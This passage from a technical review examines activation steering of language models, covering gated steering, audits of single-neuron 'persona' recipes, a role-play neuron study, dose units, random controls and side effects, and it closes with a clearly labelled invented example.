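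However, switching a behaviour off is not always harder than switching it on. In the translation models of Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, changing the tense neuron removed the old tense more often than it produced the new one. In one of Beguš's GANs, the prefix variable worked almost perfectly in both directions. It controlled nearly the whole property, so there was little left to replace it. The asymmetry probably depends on how many other routes lead to the behaviour, because any one of them can still produce it when the rest are blocked.

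### Steering only when needed

Steering at a constant strength also affects text that needs no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, address this with a gate h, a number between 0 and 1 that the method calculates for every token at every steered layer:

new activation = (1 − h) · original + h · steered

If full steering would shift an activation by 10 units, a gate of 0.9 shifts it by 9 and a gate of 0.05 shifts it by 0.5. The gate works with any existing steering method.

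To train the gate, the researchers collect examples of unwanted text, such as toxic comments, and neutral text that steering should not change. At each layer, they train a logistic regression to distinguish the two, and h is its estimated probability that a token is of the unwanted kind. They train on the average activation of each example because the individual toxic words are not labelled. The gate may therefore be less accurate on single tokens than on whole passages.

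Gated steering reduced toxicity with less damage to the model's other abilities than the same steering without a gate, and it outperformed three earlier conditional methods. A version that learns the gate and the steering together needed the neutral examples. Without a penalty for changing neutral text, its gates settled close to 1 for every token, which is the same as having no gate.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also measures how closely the activation at each token matches a behaviour. It selects the autoencoder features that differ most between text with the behaviour and neutral text, and combines their directions into one vector u. The measurement is the dot product of u with the current activation, so the autoencoder doesn't have to run while the model generates text.

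The gate mainly reduces the side effects of steering. Because h never exceeds 1, the gate can lower the strength the experimenter sets but can't raise it, although the experimenter may be able to accept a higher setting if there are fewer side effects. If a behaviour persists under full steering because other units or later layers restore it, adding a gate won't stop it.

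## Do the single-neuron recipes published for chat models hold up?

In the autumn of 2026, enthusiasts shared recipes for giving a chat model a new personality by changing one neuron. Each recipe names a layer and a neuron, with a label for the expected effect, such as "Sleepy" or "Secret obsession". Lyra's neuron-explorer, a program on GitHub, shifts a chosen neuron of a small Qwen model by a constant amount. The website Neuronary catalogues recipes.

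Independent testers soon checked the published recipes. On 25 and 26 October, N. Watson published *Persona neurons, pushed hard* and *What steering demos measure*, and M. Bowling published *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) say these audits showed that the effects vary with dose, test context and quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They conclude that many recipes are fragile or nonspecific, and cite Watson's second article for the point that a neuron's effect need not fit a single label. They give no figures from the audits, so their summary doesn't show what share of the recipes failed.

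### Thousands of personas in one model

Striking examples are easy to find when a search covers a whole model. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* tested each of the model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons by shifting it up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." At this rate, about one random push in 26 produces a persona, so one odd reply is weak evidence that the neuron has a stable connection with that persona.

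The search also favoured extreme results. It started with a shift 1.25 times as long as the residual stream, reduced it in steps to as little as 0.5 if the reply was incoherent, and kept the first coherent reply. It generated 1.89 million replies in total, so at least 38% of the pushes must have given incoherent text at 1.25. Another language model sorted the replies, and no person has checked its labels.

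Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the makers altered only how they grouped the prompts into batches. Grouping affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the text may then differ. The personas were more stable than the wording. The makers reran 580 clear ones in three batch layouts, and 536 (92%) reappeared. Quantisation usually changes a model's calculations far more than batch layout does, so it could plausibly weaken or alter the effect of a recipe that works at full precision.

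*Who does Talkie say it is?* adapted this procedure to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie often claims to be a historical person even with its neurons unchanged, so counting personas alone doesn't measure the effect of the pushes. Breen, who wrote the page, treats a surprising reply as a lead for further tests. The page highlights 42 discoveries, which an AI agent selected for surprise, specificity and readability from a search of nearly 6,000 pushes and 813 pairs of neurons.

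The choice of prompts can also make an effect look more general than it is. *These neurons control territorial claims*, by Benson, presents 14 neurons of Qwen3.5-4B that change which country the model names as the owner of a territory. It includes prompts that Benson chose to make each neuron's influence visible. These show that a neuron can change an answer, but not how often it would do so on other questions about the same territories.

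### Why a dose from one tool may not work in another

Chawla and Dhiman follow Lyra in stating the dose relative to the length of the residual stream. For a dose d, they change a neuron's activation by:

change in activation = d · m / ‖v‖

Here v is the neuron's output column, and m is the median length of the unsteered stream after that layer. The ratio m / ‖v‖ is essentially Liu's coherence budget, so d is the dose as a fraction of that budget. If m is 50 and ‖v‖ is 2, a dose of 0.3 raises the activation by 7.5 and adds a vector of length 15.

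The value of m depends on the text used to measure it. Chawla and Dhiman use a fixed reference passage, while the Neuron Persona Library uses the "Who are you?" prompt. If m were 50 on one text and 75 on the other, the same dose would give a 50% stronger push with the second. A dose copied from a recipe into another program may therefore give a push of a different strength.

Changing the strength of an intervention can change which behaviour it produces, not just how strongly. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. The experiment shows that lengthening a vector doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. It doesn't show how often ordinary neurons behave this way, because he trained the vector to have this property.

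### Four catalogue recipes in a role-play

Chawla and Dhiman wanted to control how a fictional character responds to someone fond of them. They call the character a "distant crush", an adult who sometimes texts warmly and sometimes holds back. They first tried four recipes from Neuronary.

| Recipe | Neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Layer 21, neuron 9052 | Inserted words such as "partner" |
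| Sleepy | Layer 19, neuron 4699 | Added content about sleep |
| Second Guesser | Layer 11, neuron 1807 | Repeated the prompt or left the role |
| Secret obsession | Layer 19, neuron 5580 | Repetitive, incoherent text |

None of the recipes gave the guarded but warm style that Chawla and Dhiman wanted. This tests whether the recipes suit a new purpose and is only partly a replication. "Sleepy" arguably had the effect its label describes. Chawla and Dhiman also report results at only one dose, without stating what it was, so "Secret obsession" might have worked better at a lower dose.

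The repeated keywords may come from applying the shift at every token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", and a constant shift overrides this gating. If a neuron normally makes the word "partner" more likely in sentences about couples, shifting it at every token would make the word more likely in every sentence. Nobody has tested this explanation on the catalogue's neurons.

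### Finding a neuron with eight pairs of replies

Chawla and Dhiman then searched Qwen3.5-4B for a neuron of their own. The model has 32 layers with 9,216 feed-forward neurons each, or 294,912 in total. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. To "Can we meet again soon?", for example, the guarded reply begins "Maybe next week" and the eager one begins "Yes, please!" They ran each written reply through the model and averaged every neuron's activation over the reply's tokens. The score of a neuron is:

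q = (‖v‖ / m) · average of (activation on guarded reply − activation on eager reply)

The average covers the eight pairs. The factor ‖v‖ / m converts the difference in activation into the same units as the dose. With m at 50 and ‖v‖ at 2 as before, a neuron that averages 1 on guarded replies and 0.25 on eager ones has a score of 0.03, meaning that its contribution to the stream differs between the two kinds of reply by 3% of the stream's usual length. Raising a neuron with a positive score should make replies more guarded, as should lowering one with a negative score. The researchers ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their scores.

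For the neuron in this example, a dose of 0.3 would be ten times the natural difference between guarded and eager replies. Chawla and Dhiman don't report the score of the neuron they chose, so it is unclear how far their doses exceed its natural difference.

With only eight pairs, the search can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with emotional distance. All eight eager replies contain an exclamation mark and none of the guarded ones do, so a neuron that responds to exclamation marks could rank highly. The ranking can only suggest candidates, which then have to be tested by steering them.

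The choice of which replies to compare mattered a great deal. The researchers first compared guarded replies with ones in the style of an AI assistant, and the neurons they found had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. After rewriting both sets in the character's voice, they found neuron 7515 of layer 9. At a dose of 0.6 the character coldly refused invitations, and at −0.6 it was effusively warm. At 0.3 it declined but suggested an alternative, which was close to the style they wanted.

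They also combined this neuron with an affection neuron from the catalogue, neuron 4810 of layer 13. The replies became cute instead of guarded at every dose they tried. Two controls that are useful separately aren't necessarily useful together. Hewitt describes a more extreme case, where two trained vectors each steer towards their own task but their sum steers towards an unrelated task.

### Distance on single messages

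In the final test, Chawla and Dhiman used eight new social messages and one arithmetic question, and randomly sampled three replies to each. The instruction was the same in every condition. It told the model that it was Sam, a 27-year-old human texting a friend, and described no personality. Three language models from different companies rated the replies without being told which neuron had been changed. On the distance scale, 1 means fully engaged and 5 means holding back or noncommittal.

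| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in layer 9, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Neuron 7515 had a clearly larger effect than any of the three random neurons, but each of those also made the character more distant on average. The strongest produced 38% to 48% of neuron 7515's effect, depending on the rater, so comparing neuron 7515 only with the unsteered model would have overstated how much of the effect was specific to it. At 0.3, its advantage over the strongest random neuron was about one point on the five-point scale. Three random neurons out of 9,216 are too few to show how many others in the layer would work as well as neuron 7515.

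The raters' agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on which model did the rating. Raters B and C gave identical distance scores to 256 of 324 replies. But all three raters judged the same texts, so their agreement doesn't show whether new prompts or new samples would give the same result.

In an earlier test with a range of doses, distance generally rose with the dose up to 0.4. At 0.5 it stopped rising and coherence fell, so the replies became vaguer instead of colder. That limit may depend on the prompts, since the first trials had produced coherent refusals at 0.6. With negative doses, replies stayed coherent down to −0.5 for neuron 7515 but collapsed at −0.5 for the random neuron used for comparison. In Liu's tests on other Qwen models, random neurons typically caused collapse only at about three times that dose, although Liu measured collapse by repeated words and Chawla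 and Dhiman used ratings of coherence.

### Switching between warm and cool

A model playing a distant crush has to change mood during a conversation, so Chawla and Dhiman varied the dose from one reply to the next. They used 0.3 for a cool reply and −0.3 for a warm one, on a schedule they set in advance. The final test had three six-turn conversations, repeated with three random seeds.

| Rater | Dose 0.3 (cool) | Dose −0.3 (warm) | No steering |
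|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.38 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| B | 3.43 | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| C | 3.05 | 1.39 | 1.52 |

The schedules contained 24 planned mood switches. Depending on the rater, neuron 7515 moved the replies in the planned direction in 21, 19 or 18 of them, and in the opposite direction in one or two. A random neuron in the same layer moved the replies in the planned direction in 7, 9 or 8 cases and in the opposite direction in 12, 8 or 7, roughly as expected if its dose had no consistent effect on mood.

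An earlier round with irregular schedules gave a weaker result. With the target neuron, the rated distance changed in the planned direction at 34 of 57 switches, changed in the opposite direction at one and stayed the same at 22. With the random neuron, it changed as planned at 18 and in the opposite direction at nine. The better figures in the final round may come from the revised instruction, the new conversations or chance. The researchers did not repeat the two rounds under matched conditions.

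The negative dose seems to have added little. Warm turns were about as distant as unsteered ones, which suggests that the model was already accommodating by default. Alternating between 0.3 and no steering would probably have produced much the same pattern. Unsteered replies were also already near the minimum of the distance scale, so the scale could register little extra warmth.

Part of each switch may come from the conversation itself. Each version of a conversation kept its own earlier replies, so the model read any previous cold answer before writing the next one. With alternating doses, distance changed from one reply to the next by an average of 1.40 for neuron 7515 and 0.77 for a random neuron. Without steering, it changed by 0.65, nearly half as much as with neuron 7515.

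### Is the character distant or just unhelpful?

The arithmetic question revealed a side effect of the steering. Asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials, and characters steered with random neurons did so in eight of nine. With neuron 7515 at 0.3, the character gave the answer in only one of three trials. In some replies it dismissed the question with "Who cares about math". Every number it gave was correct, so the steering seems to have reduced its willingness to answer rather than its ability to multiply. At 0.4 it answered in two of three trials, which suggests that three trials are too few to measure how often this happens.

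Chawla and Dhiman wanted a character who holds back from closeness, and they say general disengagement could be mistaken for it. Refusing to do arithmetic might suit an aloof character and so count as success, but it could also be general disengagement, and their distance scale doesn't separate the two. The arithmetic replies also count toward the single-message averages. Two evasive answers out of 27 replies could raise the average by up to 0.3 points, a noticeable share of the neuron's advantage over the random neurons.

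The effect was much weaker outside the role-play, so the neuron doesn't control coldness consistently across contexts. On six ordinary assistant tasks without the character instruction, a dose of 0.3 lowered rated warmth from 3.28 to 3.06 out of 5, and 0.5 lowered it to 2.78. Task completion fell only slightly, from 4.06 to 3.97 at the lower dose and 3.89 at the higher. Within the role-play, coherence fell from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6, and steering sometimes made the model break character.

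Even there, the control was incomplete. One reply to news of a new job began "OMG that's insane", although the dose was 0.3 throughout. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer rated many pairs of replies about the same, but whenever the reviewer noticed a difference, the reply steered with the target neuron seemed more distant than the one steered with the random neuron. The paper gives no counts, and it reports that two colleagues agreed but includes no records of their individual answers.

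These results support a real effect, but only in one model, with one character and a few prompts, where neuron 7515 makes replies more distant than three random neurons do. The final test used new messages, which guards against choosing a neuron that works only on the original eight. This doesn't remove the effects of exploratory selection, because the researchers had already tried several contrasts, neurons and doses, and had rewritten the character instruction when the model kept calling itself an AI. They also ran every test at 16-bit precision, so it is unknown whether the recipe would still work after quantisation, which reportedly changed other recipes.

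The study also doesn't show that changing a neuron is a good way to get a distant character. Chawla and Dhiman didn't compare it with simply instructing the model to be guarded, which would need no access to its activations. They also didn't test a steering vector, which they could have computed from the same eight pairs of replies. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained steering methods on other behaviours and found that neurons steered open models about as well. They used an AI agent or a similarity search to help choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most and what it contributes to the model's output. A recipe may therefore work poorly more because of how someone chose the neuron than because single neurons generally steer poorly.

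## What must be tested before an effect counts as a reliable control?

The way researchers measure steering can create an effect or hide one. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested whether larger language models are easier to steer, using 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With a common procedure, steering seemed to work better as the models grew, but the trend disappeared when they measured it more carefully.

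### Did steering improve with model size?

Wu and colleagues steered models towards a concept such as Paris by adding a steering vector, the average difference in the residual stream between sentences about Paris and neutral ones. They first used the same multiplier and relative depth in every model, and measured how much the probability of the first target token rose. On this measure, the effect grew steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

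The same multiplier gave some models more than twice the relative dose of others, because the length of d varied between 12% and 27% of the stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. The researchers corrected this by stating the dose as a fraction c of the stream's length, much as Chawla and Dhiman did.

They also changed the output measure to the log probability of words for the target minus that of words for a matched control, such as Tokyo. On a log scale, doubling a probability from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as doubling it from 10% to 20%, even though the first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the second adds ten points. Finally, they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested those settings on others, rather than fixing them in advance. Every model did best about 80% of the way through its layers.

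Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting the output measure, the units, or the layer and strength is enough to remove the trend, but their experiment shows this only for the output measure. They tested all four combinations of the other two choices and found no significant trend, but every combination already used the log measure. They don't report what happens to the first-token probability when only the units, or only the layer and strength, are changed.

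For the corrected results, a concept passed if its own direction favoured its words over the control's, the control's direction did the opposite, and random directions had no such effect.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | Pass rate, both chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

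With the fixed setting, steering could appear to get worse as models get larger. With the better settings, the average effect was about 12 on the log scale and rose by 0.31 with each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). This interval accounts for variation between concepts but not between models. An ordinary regression on the five models' averages gives a similar slope with an interval of about −3.7 to 4.3, so a substantial trend in either direction remains possible.

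Within each model, the effect rose with steering strength, peaked at a low or middling strength, and then fell. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a Paris direction at c = 0.2 moved a story about morning coffee to a street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model only repeated "Paris" and related words. Wu and colleagues searched strengths from 0.25 to 4 in the Qwen models and scored probabilities rather than generated text, so some concepts may have passed at strengths that would make longer text unreadable.

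### Why did the most selective neurons fail?

Wu and colleagues also looked for single neurons that respond to one concept. They measured selectivity with d′, the gap between a neuron's average activation on the concept and its average on other text, divided by the typical spread of its activations:

d′ = (μ_concept − μ_other) / σ

If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their means classifies 84% of examples correctly at a d′ of 2 and 99.9% at a d′ of 6. In one representative model, the selected neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the text used to find them and about 2 on new text. For several concepts, the d′ on new text was lower than for "pseudo-concepts" with no real content.

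Even the most selective neurons didn't work as controls. Clamping one degraded the output without producing the concept, whereas a direction spread over many dimensions did steer the model. The paper doesn't report how strongly the neurons were clamped or how often clamping worked, so the result is hard to compare with other single-neuron experiments.

Liu's language and arithmetic neurons, by contrast, each produced a complete switch. The arithmetic neuron did so even when the prompt contained worked examples of addition. The random neurons Liu used for comparison produced no switch, and the model still wrote fluent English or added correctly.

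Both results can be true because the two studies tested different neurons for different purposes. Selectivity describes which inputs activate a neuron, but how well the neuron steers depends on its output column and on how later layers respond. Liu judged neurons by their effect on the output at a range of doses, which gradient rankings had failed to predict. The behaviours also differ, since a model always has to choose a language but rarely has to mention Paris. Clamping a neuron at one value can also overshoot a narrow usable range. Liu's results show that some neurons can control a model, and Wu and colleagues' results show that high selectivity is a poor way to find them.

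Steering by a fixed amount may also be part of the problem. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing one arbitrary coordinate by a fixed amount in every block rarely steered a model, but that varying the amount with the context could work. Because the coordinate had no known meaning, most of the useful information must have been in the varying amounts.

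### Held-out selection

A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that look selective by luck, especially with only a few sentences per concept. Testing the selected neuron on examples not used in the search exposes this error. Wu and colleagues found neurons that looked like nearly perfect detectors on the original examples but performed worse on new ones.

The same rule applies to the researcher's other choices, including the layer, the strength and the wording of the instruction. Wu and colleagues divided their 24 concepts into four groups, chose the layer and strength using three of them, and scored the fourth. A researcher testing a single neuron for one intended effect can split the prompts instead, choosing all the settings on one set and running the final test on another.

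### Dose in comparable units

Comparing neurons by raw activation values can make one look stronger than another only because it received a larger push. Dividing each push by the length of the residual stream vector removes the most obvious difference, but two pushes of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched interventions by their effect on unrelated text. They measured this effect with the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's output probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. For a small dose c along a direction v, it is approximately

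KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

Here F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each direction. If vᵀFv is 1 for one neuron and 16 for another, the same dose disturbs the output 16 times as much when applied to the second neuron, by this measure. To match the two disturbances, the second neuron must get a quarter of the dose. The match holds only for the neutral text used to measure it.

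### Dose-matched random controls

Dose-matched random controls separate a specific effect from general disturbance only if the experimenter uses enough of them. Chawla and Dhiman used three random neurons in their final test, and an ordinary neuron has a one in four chance of beating all three. With ten random neurons the chance is 9%, and with 99 it is 1%.

The choice of comparison directions also matters. Luo and colleagues took a steering vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes and compared it with three sets of 320 directions at matched KL divergence. The vector raised the score for the desired answer by 4.23.

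| Comparison directions | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Stronger than the steering vector | Cosine with the vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Built from the same pairs with labels randomly swapped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

Fully random directions are easy to beat because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the steering vector in a space of thousands of dimensions. The directions with swapped labels are a harder test, which the vector failed at the researchers' strict threshold. But many of those directions resembled the vector. The four that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the vector, so they were closer to copies than to independent controls. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with the test result.

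For a single neuron, the natural comparison is with scaling other neurons in the same layer, preferably ones that are about as active. If scaling one of them also produces the effect, comparing its output column with the target neuron's would show whether the two just push the residual stream in similar directions.

### The opposite direction

If a positive dose makes a behaviour more common, a negative dose should usually make it less common. If both doses shift the behaviour in the same direction, as with Rahmanisa and colleagues' English neurons in Gemma, this suggests that the intervention is disturbing the model rather than controlling the behaviour. Reversing Luo and colleagues' vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, so it passed this test.

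The test is especially useful for yes/no questions, where a strong push can change the answer without carrying any relevant information. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" depends on the difference Δ between their scores:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A model that firmly answers "no" has a large negative Δ. If steering garbles the information that favored "no", the scores for "yes" and "no" move closer together, Δ approaches zero, and p(yes) rises towards 50%. With random sampling, the model then sometimes answers "yes".

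In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a "thought" to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and asked the model whether it had detected one. Without the addition, Δ, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", was −3.96, which gives "yes" a probability of about 2%. A strong addition at the first layer raised Δ by 3.19, and the probability to about 32%. Counting any rise as a detection gave an accuracy of 97.3%. But the same addition raised Δ by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical.

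*Introspection or confusion?* describes the same pattern in Mistral-Small and several smaller models, which sometimes answered "yes" to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" under strong steering. The author attributes this to Δ drifting towards zero. Hahami and colleagues used only control questions whose correct answer is "no", so we can't tell from their data whether the cause is this drift or a general bias towards "yes". Adding questions that the model normally answers with "yes" would separate the two, because drift would make "yes" less likely on those questions. In the later layers, their steering slightly favoured "no", so drift towards zero can't explain all their results.

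Larger models may behave differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similar additions didn't make Claude Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, though very strong ones made its answers incoherent. However, counting answers can miss a shift in Δ too small to change the answer.

A better design makes the model choose between options that a general bias affects equally. When Hahami and colleagues changed the activations on one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

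### Ablation as well as amplification

Ablation can show that a model normally uses a neuron, which amplification alone can't, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher chose the neurons. Wu and colleagues zeroed small groups of neurons linked to Chinese or English. They first ranked the neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates a neuron's influence on the output. Zeroing the top Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the top English neurons had a clear selective effect in only five.

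A second ranking sorted the neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were in one language than the other. With this ranking, the Chinese and the English neurons each had a selective effect in seven of the nine models. A researcher who used only the first ranking might miss the English neurons and conclude that English has none of its own. Ablation and amplification therefore need to target the same neurons for their results to be comparable.

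### New prompts and new formats

An intervention can look successful because of an accidental feature of the test. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". On new questions with the same letter assignments, steering raised the intended answer's score relative to its alternative by 4.63.

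The researchers then kept the vectors and changed the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The score of the intended answer now fell by 0.33, while the score of the letter that had originally stood for it still rose by 3.00 over its alternative. In all five rearrangements tested, the effect followed the old letters more than the meaning. On another set of moral judgements it followed the meaning more, so the problem depends on the task.

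New prompts can also reveal side effects that measuring only the target concept would miss. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up steering in English and tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A steering vector calculated as a simple difference between averages increased the target concept by about 0.31 points, on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. But its damage to the relevance of the answers rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and its damage to fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

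The effect should be tested under other conditions too. Quantisation, to which the persona-neuron audits attributed some changes, made little difference in one check by Wu and colleagues. The average effect in Qwen3-32B was 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at the other. That check used directions over many dimensions, so it doesn't show that single-neuron recipes would be equally stable. In speech GANs, which have no prompt, the other latent variables play a role similar to the prompt's. In the nasality study, for example, one variable's effect depended on the value of another.

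### Effects on unrelated tasks

Steering can succeed at its target and still make a model much worse at other tasks. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (February 2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues measured this loss with 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They steered two Llama models with Auto Steer, which picks several sparse autoencoder features and sets their values to match a description such as "be funny". They tested 14 descriptions, and another language model rated the answers.

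| Model and method | Intended behaviour (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, feature steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, feature steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Feature steering produced more of the intended behaviour than a prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The loss varied with the behaviour. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, while steering it to be "concise" left it at 60.8%. An answer without the required marker counted as wrong, so part of the loss may come from broken formatting. The comparison also uses only the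 steering strengths set by the tool, and weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

These problems affect steering vectors as well as single neurons. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 behaviours in two chat models. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, but they looked at individual questions. For several behaviours, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. Some vectors also worked better when the desired answer was option A, and others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data.

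Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem on 36 behaviours in Llama 2. Steering helped on average but moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. Behaviours tended to be easier to steer when the differences between individual pairs of examples agreed closely in direction, and when d′ along the steering vector was high. d′ was therefore useful for whole directions, although it had failed as a guide to single neurons for Wu and colleagues.

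Results also vary between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three other steering methods on up to 36 models, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse.

Comparisons with prompting have also been disappointing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods for adding 500 concepts to the answers of two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but any zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't make up for garbled text by mentioning the concept more often.

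Prompting averaged 0.89, and the best form of fine-tuning averaged 0.74. The best steering method, which learned its direction by training, reached 0.54. A simple difference between averages scored 0.24, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.17. Stronger steering made answers less relevant for every method.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later narrowed the gap with autoencoder features selected and labelled using tagged forum posts. These features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but still didn't match prompting.

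By October 2026, some steering methods scored higher than prompting on *AxBench*. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Every steering method that put more of the target concept into the answers than prompting did also caused more damage on average. The average gives each kind of damage equal weight, which may not suit every use. On the smaller of their two models, the strongest method raised the concept score by 1.31 points on English prompts, compared with 0.96 for prompting.

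### An invented neuron

As a made-up example, suppose a researcher uses 30 pairs of formal and casual replies to find a neuron that seems to make a chat model write formally. The researcher then fixes the steering strength at 0.25 times the length of the residual stream vector. On 200 new English prompts, steering raises the share of formal replies from 20% to 70%.

| Test | Invented result | Outcome |
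|---|---|---|
| Held-out selection | d′ of 5.2 on the original pairs, 2.4 on 30 new pairs | Pass |
| Comparable dose | Same KL on neutral text for this neuron and all controls | Pass |
| Random controls | At most 34% formal replies with any of 99 random neurons | Pass |
| Opposite direction | 6% formal replies at a dose of −0.25 | Pass |
| Ablation | 95% formal replies when users ask for them, 94% with the neuron at zero | Fail |
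| New prompts | In Spanish, 22% formal replies without steering, 29% with it | Fail |
| Unrelated tasks | Accuracy on 500 maths questions falls from 80% to 69% | Fail |

The neuron has a real and specific effect on English replies. Its d′ fell by more than half on new pairs but stayed well above zero, and none of the 99 random neurons came close to 70%. The result at the opposite dose makes it unlikely that general disturbance explains the effect.

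The failed ablation test means that the model can write formally without this neuron. That doesn't matter to someone who wants more formal replies, but setting the neuron to zero would not prevent them. In Spanish, the rise of seven points on 200 prompts could be chance, so the label "formal" should at least be narrowed to "formal in English".

The drop in maths accuracy is the most serious problem in practice. Lowering the dose to 0.12 brings accuracy back to 78%, but only 38% of replies are formal at that dose. Instructing the model to write formally makes 96% of replies formal and leaves accuracy at 80%. The researcher can fairly report that the neuron promotes formal English, but the instruction is a better choice for a developer who needs formal replies.
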